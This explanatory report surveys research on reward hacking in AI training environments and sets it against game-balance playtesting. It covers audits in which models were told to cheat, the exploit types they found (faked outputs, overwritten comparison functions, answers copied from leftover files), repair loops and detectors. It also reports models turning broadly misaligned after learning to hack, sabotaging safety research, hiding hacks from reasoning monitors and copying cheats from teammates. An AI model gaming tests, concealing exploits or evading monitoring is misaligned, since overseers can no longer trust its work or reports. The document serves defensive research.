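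Most of these bugs are broken quests, misplaced objects and wrong instructions, which are very different from degenerate strategies. Riot did include some balance problems, such as an important item that appears 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. That makes a quest tedious, and a model can detect it by playing the quest once. To detect that a strategy is too strong, the model would have to become good at the game and try many alternatives.

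Models that play through the screen, as people do, still have trouble with quick timing and small buttons. Luo and colleagues cite a test on 20 games in which such agents succeeded within ten attempts 68 to 76% of the time, against 92% for humans, and these two problems caused most of the failures. Buddy avoids both problems by using commands, which suits quests better than fighting games.

Buddy offers a cheap way to vary how the game is played. Maniar and Banatt told one agent to win through heroic conquest and another to avoid unnecessary conflict, and they took different routes and finished different quests. A designer could just as easily tell an agent to find the most unfair way to win. A full playthrough with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, cost a median of $0.69, so a studio could afford thousands of them. But the agents would need to play with normal combat. In the runs that produced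 this price, the player was invincible and won every fight instantly, so no weapon could have stood out as too strong.

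## Searching AI training environments for flaws before training

Companies that train AI models also have agents look for exploits in training environments before using them.

The problem closely resembles the one game designers face. The reward function and the verifier are the rules, the model in training is the player, and a reward hack is the degenerate strategy. The match isn't exact, because a degenerate strategy is legal while a reward hack may break the task's written instructions. But training depends only on the reward, so a hack that gets past the verifier is effectively legal. The scale also differs, because *Magic*'s designers test one game, while a developer may train a model in thousands of environments, each with its own rules.

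A flaw in one environment can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 of its own environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the resulting model attacked computer systems and tampered with its own reward to score well. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that the model also tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

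In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to check them. It flagged more than 10% for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The company doesn't say how many of these a model could have hacked, but other researchers have measured hackability directly by attacking environments.

### What attackers find when told to cheat

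In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer, for example to configure a server. They gave each task to three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) with an added instruction to pass the verifier without doing the work. The models couldn't see the verifier's code.

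The attackers passed the verifier 4,848 times. Some of those passes were legitimate solutions, so another model judged each one and classed 3,632 as hacks. The hacks came from 409 environments, or 22% of the total. The team checked the first 49 of these environments by hand and found no false alarms. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which many developers use to compare models, 47 of the 89 environments had at least one hack.

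Earlier counts from overlapping teams were lower. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) puts the share of hackable environments at 16%. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted an environment only if it failed a second, more thorough round of attacks, and found 331, including only 14 in Terminal Bench 2.0. The share depends on what the auditors accept as a hack. Even at the lowest of these rates, about one environment in six could reward a model for cheating.

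Bercovich and colleagues also sorted the hacks by type. About 62% passed the tests but contained no real logic, and 29% made up the expected output. Others followed the instructions literally but ignored their purpose, read answers that the agent should not have seen, or tampered with tools that the verifier relied on. Many tasks had several unrelated flaws. In one task, which asked for a working virtual display, the attackers could fake the installed software, the running program or the tool that reported the result, so fixing one of these flaws would have left the other two.

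Models explicitly told to cheat didn't always do so. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 1,119 times but solved the task honestly 1,027 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 1,495 times and gave only 38 honest solutions. Wizards of the Coast might have had the same trouble with "break the card" days, since a tester who enjoys building good decks may keep building them instead of trying to break the card. Auditors should check that their attackers actually tried to exploit an environment before concluding that it is safe.

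### What the attacker knows

In a separate test on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Zeng and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer models different amounts of help. The table shows how often deliberate attempts to cheat a verifier earned the reward (the attack success rate) before the team made any repairs.

| Attacker | No help | Shown publicly known exploits | Shown the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
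| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

The team had chosen tasks that a weaker model could solve honestly, so these rates may not hold for terminal tasks in general. On these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing from a list of known exploits, but its success rate more than tripled when it could read the verifier's code. Developers can show their attackers this code, which the model in training normally can't see. Game designers have no such advantage over players, because everyone can read the cards.

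Repeating an attack helps less than the simple formula from the beginning suggests. Each attacker had three attempts per task. If GPT-5.6-Sol had a 43.5% chance of success on every attempt, it would have hacked 1 − (1 − 0.435)^3 = 82% of the tasks at least once, but it hacked only 69%. Attacks succeeded almost every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Adding a different attacker may therefore help more than giving the same one another attempt, as with human playtesters.

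### Checking that an exploit is really wrong

An attacker that passes the tests may have solved the task by accident, so Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compares every supposed exploit with a reference solution.

Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. The reference solution for each is a fix that is known to work, and the verifier is a set of tests. The audit went as follows:

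1. An attacker reads the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and proposes up to three changes to the code that pass the tests without fixing the bug.
2. The tests run on each proposal.
3. A program compares the text of every passing proposal with the reference fix and throws out copies.
4. Another program runs the remaining proposals and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs. A proposal counts as an exploit only if it gives a different result on at least one.

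Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks (28.6%). On three of them it had submitted the reference fix or an equivalent, so 11 tasks (22.4%) were found to be hackable.

The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%, and 35 different tasks overall. The tests had not changed, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the environment. The computer player's skill limited the *Hearthstone* deck searches in the same way. A developer who declares an environment safe after testing it with one model should expect a better model to find more flaws.

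The check matters even more when the attacker doesn't know the reference fix. Rajan repeated the Sonnet 5.5 attack without the 30-line excerpt, and 28 of the 91 passing proposals were the reference fix. The model named one of them a "minimal true fix". Many bugs need only a line or two of new code, so the shortest way to pass the tests is often to fix the bug. The model may also have remembered some of the fixes from its training. After Rajan removed those 28 proposals, the hackable share was 32.0%.

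Without the check, a developer might respond to such false alarms by tightening the tests until they reject correct work. Game designers face the same danger, as Sirlin estimates that 99% of complaints about overpowered tactics are wrong. But designers have no reference deck to compare with a suspicious deck, so they have to judge whether it spoils the game.

A difference from the reference fix doesn't prove that a proposal is wrong either, since a bug can have more than one good fix. Rajan therefore also did a stricter count, which included only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. By that count, Sonnet 4 hacked 8.2% of the tasks and Sonnet 5.5 hacked 21.8%. The tasks came from only two software projects, so the gap between the two attackers is more informative than either rate.

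### Wrong answers that had already earned reward

Rajan also looked for wrong answers in data that developers had already used to train a model. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, learned from 5,016 recorded attempts at programming tasks. Its developers kept each attempt because the resulting code passed the tests.

Rajan ran 873 attempted fixes beside the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer on a case that the bug report described. A model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873). Most of the rest differed harmlessly, for instance in the order of a list. A second model was stricter, and at least one of the two judged 10.5% of the 873 wrong, but no person labelled the cases.

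One of the wrong fixes checked for the exact case in the test and skipped it. Another removed security checks from a login service. The model had learned from both as examples of good work. The same kind of audit found that 5.4% of the fixes were wrong in a second training set and 2.3% in a sample from one that Nvidia released in October 2026.

These percentages are much lower than the attack rates because the attempts were ordinary work. But ordinary work can expose flaws that an attacker misses. On DeepSWE, a newer set of coding tasks, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing solutions that leading models had submitted to other DeepSWE tasks and confirmed that 12 were wrong. Those 12 came from eight tasks on which the attack had found nothing. Public test servers help game studios similarly, because people who are just playing go to places that a specialist has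 no reason to visit.

Simple tests can find some flaws that a deliberate attack misses. Rajan had an agent attack 61 scientific tasks for up to an hour each, and it failed on all of them. A much simpler program then took the correct output for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted it in known ways, such as by rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or deleting values. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows in a table and its smallest value, so it gave full reward to a table with its main answers missing.

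What a test finds depends on its goal, as with the agents on Electronic Arts' game maps. An attacker looks for a shortcut, while the spoiled outputs test how much error a verifier accepts. A developer needs both, and testing with spoiled outputs costs almost nothing because it doesn't use a language model.

### Xiaomi's hack agent

Xiaomi attacked its own training environments to find flaws before training its MiMo-V2.6 models. According to the company's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), earlier versions of the models had often found a published fix for a bug instead of working one out. The team therefore removed old build files and later versions of the code from each environment, and cut off access to outside sources. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes similar preparation for another model.

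A dedicated hack agent then searched the cleaned environments for flaws the team had missed. The team guided it with examples from the early experiments, such as solutions recovered from leftover files. The agent tried these known exploits and looked for new ones, and it found many that the team had never seen during training.

The team repeatedly improved its cleanup, ran the agent again, and found more flaws. Xiaomi doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that an agent with an easy way to cheat doesn't need a harder one, so some flaws appear only after someone removes the easy ways. The same thing happened with OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, and RAID is designed to make it happen.

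The team stopped when the hack agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. This rule is sensible, but how well it works depends on the agent's skill and how many attempts it makes. If the agent finds a certain flaw in one attempt out of twenty, on average, it would miss the flaw 60% of the time when given ten attempts. The model in training made 16 attempts each time a task came up, so with the same chance per attempt, it would have a 56% chance of finding the flaw the first time it saw the task. A model that hasn't been told to cheat will usually be less likely to find the flaw, but if it does, the reward encourages it to use the flaw again.

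During training, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both of Xiaomi's models, and the system set the reward for each confirmed hack to zero. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would still be about 500 hacks per step. These figures exclude undetected hacks.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the hack agent contributed. Xiaomi also restricted network access, withheld reward for confirmed hacks, and had earlier trained the models on examples of corrected cheating. A second training run without the hack agent would have isolated its effect, but the larger model's run cost $2.6 million.

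### Planting flaws to test a detector

Finding few hacks is reassuring only if the detector works. To test the detector, a developer needs recordings in which they already know whether the model cheated.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) produced such recordings in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the flaws themselves. They connected text games such as *Wordle* to a small set of files and hid the answer in one. The program running the game records each time the agent opens that file, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behavior. In other games, they planted a bug in the code or left the opponent's instructions where the agent could read or change them.

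*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder to each of 89 terminal tasks, containing the reference solution, the tests and a note identifying them as files for checking the task. When given no warning, five leading models opened these files in 23% to 48% of their runs. A general warning not to exploit flaws reduced the rate for four of the models, to between 12% and 25%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 48% to 60%.

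Three of the models stopped reading the folder entirely when directly ordered not to, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the files in 16% of its runs. A developer can give such an order only about a flaw it already knows about, and would do better to remove that flaw. Game designers who ask players not to use a strong tactic have much the same problem.

Both studies planted flaws to measure how often models cheat, but the recordings can also be used to test a detector. If the file log shows 50 hacks and the detector flags 40 of them, it catches 80%. Game researchers plant bugs to test automated playtesters for the same reason. Both tests are limited to the flaws someone thought to plant, so a detector that flags an opened file may still miss a subtler hack.

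*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six language models detected hacks in about 5,000 examples that other researchers had labelled. The best model rated a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer 96% of the time. But the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks involving tools, which most resemble the environments in these audits.

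The best detector also flagged 3.5% of honest answers. In a training step with 25,000 attempts and 500 hacks, it would raise about 860 false alarms. Even if it caught every hack, nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. People who review such flags may get used to dismissing them. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary.

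### Forecasting when hacking will take hold

A search will probably miss some flaws, so it would help to know how soon a model is likely to start using them. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to forecast the training step at which half of a model's attempts will be hacks.

Deng and colleagues' simulator stores only the chances that an attempt at each task will be correct, a hack or something else, and doesn't run the model. At each simulated step, it uses these chances to draw a batch of attempts, then adjusts them according to which attempts earned reward. A hack on one task can also make hacking more likely on others, since a trick that works once may work again. They estimate the strength of these effects from a few real training runs.

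Ten runs of a small model were used to forecast what would happen to a larger one under eight training plans, and the typical forecast was off by 11.3%. Training the larger model five times under the same plan and using the median result gave an error of 23.5%, presumably because repeated runs vary so much.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) had already argued that hacking depends on how training unfolds as well as on loopholes in the reward. Deng and colleagues found good evidence for this. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point than models that rarely did.

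The number of attempts per task mattered. If a model has a 1% chance of hacking on each attempt, it has a 15% chance of hacking at least once in 16 attempts and a 47% chance in 64. Once a hack appears, training can reinforce it.

The order of the tasks also mattered. The common practice of starting with easy tasks led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard tasks come last and produce few honest successes to compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to choose four better orders, which in real training delayed the halfway point by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before reaching that point.

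Deng and colleagues tested this only on small models solving short programming problems, with two loopholes they had left open on purpose. The simulator also needs real runs in which the hack has already appeared and a detector has labelled it, so it can help a developer delay a known kind of hack but not anticipate one that nobody has found.

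## Repairing reward functions and watching the training run

A developer who finds a hackable environment can drop it, much as a publisher bans a card. But roughly one environment in five is hackable, so dropping them all would throw away a lot of useful tasks. Repairing the verifier keeps the task, but it changes the rules and can open new loopholes, as Wizards of the Coast found when it changed how the old card Flash worked.

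### The hacker-fixer loop

Zeng and colleagues followed their audit with an automatic repair method they call a hacker-fixer loop, in which one AI agent attacks the verifier and another repairs it. On terminal tasks, both agents used GPT-5.6-Luna, which is weaker than the models later used to test the repairs. Developers are in a similar position because they have to prepare environments for a model stronger than any they have.

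The loop works like this:

1. Isolate the verifier. Run the reference solution, note which files it changes, and from then on copy only those files into a separate sandbox for scoring. The agent doing the task can't touch anything else in that sandbox.
2. Attack. The hacker reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. Another model judges whether it cheated or solved the task honestly.
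3. Repair. The fixer studies the successful attack, then changes the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of files to copy.
4. Review the patch, and reject it if it removes a real check or changes what the task asks for.
5. Replay honest solutions from earlier runs. All of them must still pass.
6. Have a fresh solver try the task from the original instructions alone.
7. If the repair survives, return to step 2 and attack the new version. If not, tell the fixer why and let it try again.

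The loop ends when the hacker uses up its attempts without finding an exploit, or after 15 rounds.

After the replays, the fresh solver catches repairs that work only for the solutions on file. On one task, a repair passed all 11 replays, but the fresh solver then wrote an honest solution that failed because it needed a file the repair had left off the list. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept the new checks.

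The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 earned the reward per attempt on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Type of attempt | Original | Verifier isolated | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating, shown publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating, shown the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

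Isolation alone defeats most of the known exploits, but it does almost nothing against an attacker that can read the code, because that attacker can write an answer the checks will accept. The later rounds help slowly against this attacker. Two rounds lowered the rate from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the next thirteen lowered it to 63.1%.

A model in training normally can't read the verifier, so 12.1% is closer to what a developer should expect from a model that is trying to cheat. The 63.1% still matters because it means most of the tasks contain flaws that a model could find by working out what the verifier checks. The loop also worked less well on SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, where Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 35.1% of attempts without help after repair.

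Letting the weak hacker read the verifiers' code was essential. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from the hacker, Opus 5 still beat the finished verifiers 91.2% of the time if it could read their code.

### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler plan, in which they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated environment and then made a single repair to address them all. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, its attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after repeated repair with the same checks.

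In one task, for example, an agent had to write a fix for Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and at first it could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer stopped agents from replacing the tests. The hacker then replaced the function that compares answers, which came from another library, with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker found a way to overwrite that too. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers, skipped tests or ended the program early. The hacker didn't need any of these attacks while it could replace the tests, so a batch of attacks collected at the start was unlikely to contain them.

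The single repair also made the tests inaccessible, but it still relied on the comparison function, which could be replaced. Opus 5 beat the single repair in all three attempts and failed in all three against the version from the loop. *MiMo-V2.6* describes the same alternation of attack and cleanup with Xiaomi's hack agent.

### Why repairs need tests of their own

Without the checks in steps 4 to 6, the attack rate against Opus 5 fell further, to 57.5%, but honest attempts earned the reward only 71.2% of the time. An unchecked fixer drifts toward a verifier that rejects everything, since such a verifier is impossible to hack.

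Rajan measured how often models make this mistake. For hackable coding tasks, a model wrote extra tests meant to block known exploits, and Rajan ran each test on the reference fix. The reference fix failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Among the failures Rajan examined closely, the causes included a wrong file path and a test that required the opposite of the documented behavior.

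If a developer had used one of these tests, no correct solution could have earned the reward. Such a test can do more harm than wasting a task. Anthropic reports that environments that are easy to hack or impossible to solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

A repair test can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting both the correct solution and the exploit. Rajan used a model to judge whether the new tests blocked the exploits. In one run, the model rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. Across four runs, Rajan could check 61 of the model's favourable verdicts, and 31 were right.

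Running everything also exposed two bugs in Rajan's own program, neither of which had raised an error. One script skipped any part of a patch that didn't fit and ran the tests anyway. Another part was writing tests against the wrong versions of the exploits.

Model-written repairs can still be useful if a program filters out the bad ones. Rajan later kept a test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it, and found such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a set of training data. Game studios can't check a repair this easily. A studio couldn't use RAID's old agents to confirm that a change to the goalie had worked, whereas a developer can rerun a coding exploit exactly. The developer still needs a new attack to look for variations of the exploit, as with KataGo.

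Human repairs leave flaws too. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then hacked 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the new version. For one task, it submitted a table of the 16 queries in the tests instead of a program that could handle any query.

### Making cheating less convenient

All of these attackers were told to cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models cheated without being told to, and how much some basic precautions helped. The models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, did tasks such as tracing a fault in a server's log. The grading files were stored near the working files, as in many public benchmarks.

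OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. It listed the files in its workspace, noticed a folder that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers out of it in two steps.

Thaman then removed unnecessary files, protected the scoring code, checked each step of the work and randomised the intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. With the folder gone, o3 solved the log task without an exploit. These changes took little effort and didn't require anyone to think of every exploit in advance.

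The gain may not last as tasks get harder. Thaman also made versions of the tasks that took more work to solve honestly but had the same loopholes, and all 13 models cheated more on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that difficulty had a similar effect during training. They gave two small models coding problems and let them change the tests. In roughly the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new tests too. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, found most of them too hard, and after about step 25 went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that they checked nothing. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back to rewriting the tests. A developer who sees cheating fade early in a run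 therefore can't assume it won't return.

### Fixing environments during the run

*Avalon-M1*, by Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed public account of repairs during training. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They had audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

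They ran an audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Their programs looked for signs of trouble, such as an agent reading the grader's files, downloading code from the project it was supposed to fix, or receiving more than one final score. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant a trivial answer was earning points. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt what the agents had submitted and checked what it really did.

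The table lists the flaws in the rewards. Some environments had more than one kind.

| Flaw | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gave away the answer | A failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant answer scored well | A program that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest score | 16 |
| Other software did the work | A server supposedly written in the language Rust just started a Python server | 15 |
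| The environment contained the solution | The project's version history included the fix | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong thing | More tool calls earned more reward | 11 |
| The submission stored the expected outputs | A compiler looked up answers in a table | 2 |

Many of the 305 fixes were for crashes, broken tasks and grading mistakes rather than reward hacks. The team also did not train a second model without the audits, so it could not measure how much difference they made. But a search before launch had clearly not been enough. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that another team also discovered leaked solutions in its early training runs, when models copied fixes from version histories and leftover build files.

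When one route was closed, the agents often took another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the fixes from version histories in one environment, the agents downloaded the code or the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

In the compiler task, agents had to write a C compiler and could see the test programs. To stop them from storing the answers, the environment changed the names and spacing in the programs before scoring. One agent ran every test program through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. The team then altered the programs more deeply, for example by rewriting numbers and adding harmless parentheses, and the table failed 98.6% of the time. They think the only complete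 fix is to generate new test programs for every attempt.

Game designers advise their peers to "close the property, not the symptom." *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) supports this with simulated rules for areas such as drug patents and credit cards. Many patches banned an exploit's wording but left its mechanism intact, so models reworded the exploit and kept using it. A time limit on camping in a shooting game fails in the same way.

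Rewards scored by a model are no easier to fix than rewards computed by a program. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a team that retrained such a reward model using exploits the team had already found. In the next run, the reward kept rising while results on a separate benchmark improved and then fell, as they had before. The team prefers to find and penalise new exploits during training.

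Each fix can also hurt honest work. Zarov and colleagues had to correct 23 environments with problems such as blocking honest programs or hiding their results. They now test suspected blocks on real sessions and let the system reconsider them.

### A ban cannot undo what a model has learned

When Wizards banned Nadu, everyone who had mastered the deck had to play something else at the next Modern tournament. Repairing a training environment stops the exploit from earning more reward there, but training has already changed the model, which may use the same exploit elsewhere.

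If a developer notices reward hacking in time, it can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to raise a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic fixed the environments and resumed training from a point before these behaviors appeared. It had not noticed reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

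The damage can go beyond cheating on tests. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on real Anthropic coding environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking. The models that learned to hack also became misaligned in other ways. Some sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users or pretended to share their developers' aims.

Later studies have found this effect more reliably in some settings than in others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced it with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to frame a colleague or to resist monitoring, while models trained on a patched version did not. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) only partly replicated the effect with other open models.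 *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports no severe misalignment in a setting that used only reinforcement learning. Models also differ in how much they cheat on unfamiliar kinds of exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models trained on examples of exploits and then faced 13 new kinds. Without being asked to cheat, one exploited about 25% of them and the other less than 5%.

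Developers can also limit the harm when a model learns to hack. One method is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable on this task. The model still hacks, but in Jose and Stastny's experiment its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. This is probably because hacking with permission doesn't teach the model to be dishonest in general. Sirlin makes a similar distinction when he says that a player who uses a legal tactic has done nothing wrong.

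The permission apparently has to be in the prompt. Jose and Stastny also tried training a model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model seemed to believe them, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting, but they acknowledge that their misalignment rates were too low and their error bars too wide to conclude much.

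Training can also partly reverse the damage. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) studied a model that had become broadly misaligned by learning from bad medical advice. A short round of training on correct answers reduced its misaligned responses by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. In a related test that changed the data before training, deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.8%, while replacing them with good answers lowered it to 19.5%. Bad medical advice isn't reward hacking, and Epifano's result for a reward-hacking model was less conclusive. Still, the findings suggest that developers should not only remove cheating from the data but also show the model how to do those tasks properly.

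A learned hack needn't be permanent, but the developer has to know about it before choosing a remedy. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* notes that a model Anthropic deliberately trained on hackable environments could still look largely normal on broad safety tests.

### Exploits that nobody announces

Players may hide a strong strategy before a tournament, but they reveal it when they use it to win. Opponents then complain about it, copy it and post it online, so designers learn about it from them. A model has no incentive to report an exploit it finds, but its developer has a complete record of every attempt, often including the model's written reasoning, which no game studio gets from its players.

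That reasoning is useful but incomplete. Thaman found that 72% of exploits came with an explicit explanation, which usually presented the shortcut as sensible and efficient. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models that learned to hack. The models had no instruction to conceal the hacks, but the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of them in two models and nearly all in the other two.

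Punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make cheating harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models punished this way continued to cheat but stopped writing down that they intended to. Anthropic says it designed its training monitor to avoid teaching models to evade it.

Hacks can spread between agents, much as a winning deck spreads between players. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and let them read their teammates' work. When they saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, of the 172 agents who saw them, 59 still cheated.

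Whether an agent copies a cheat depends heavily on the model and the setting. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied one kind of hack in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. In their experiments, hacks spread through shared notes and written plans as well as code, and having an agent review the code reduced the number of hacks in the finished work.

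Vaid also found that warnings from honest agents and replacing the agent between problems both reduced cheating. When one agent in a team had cheated, 61 of 80 teammates followed. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the increase disappeared.
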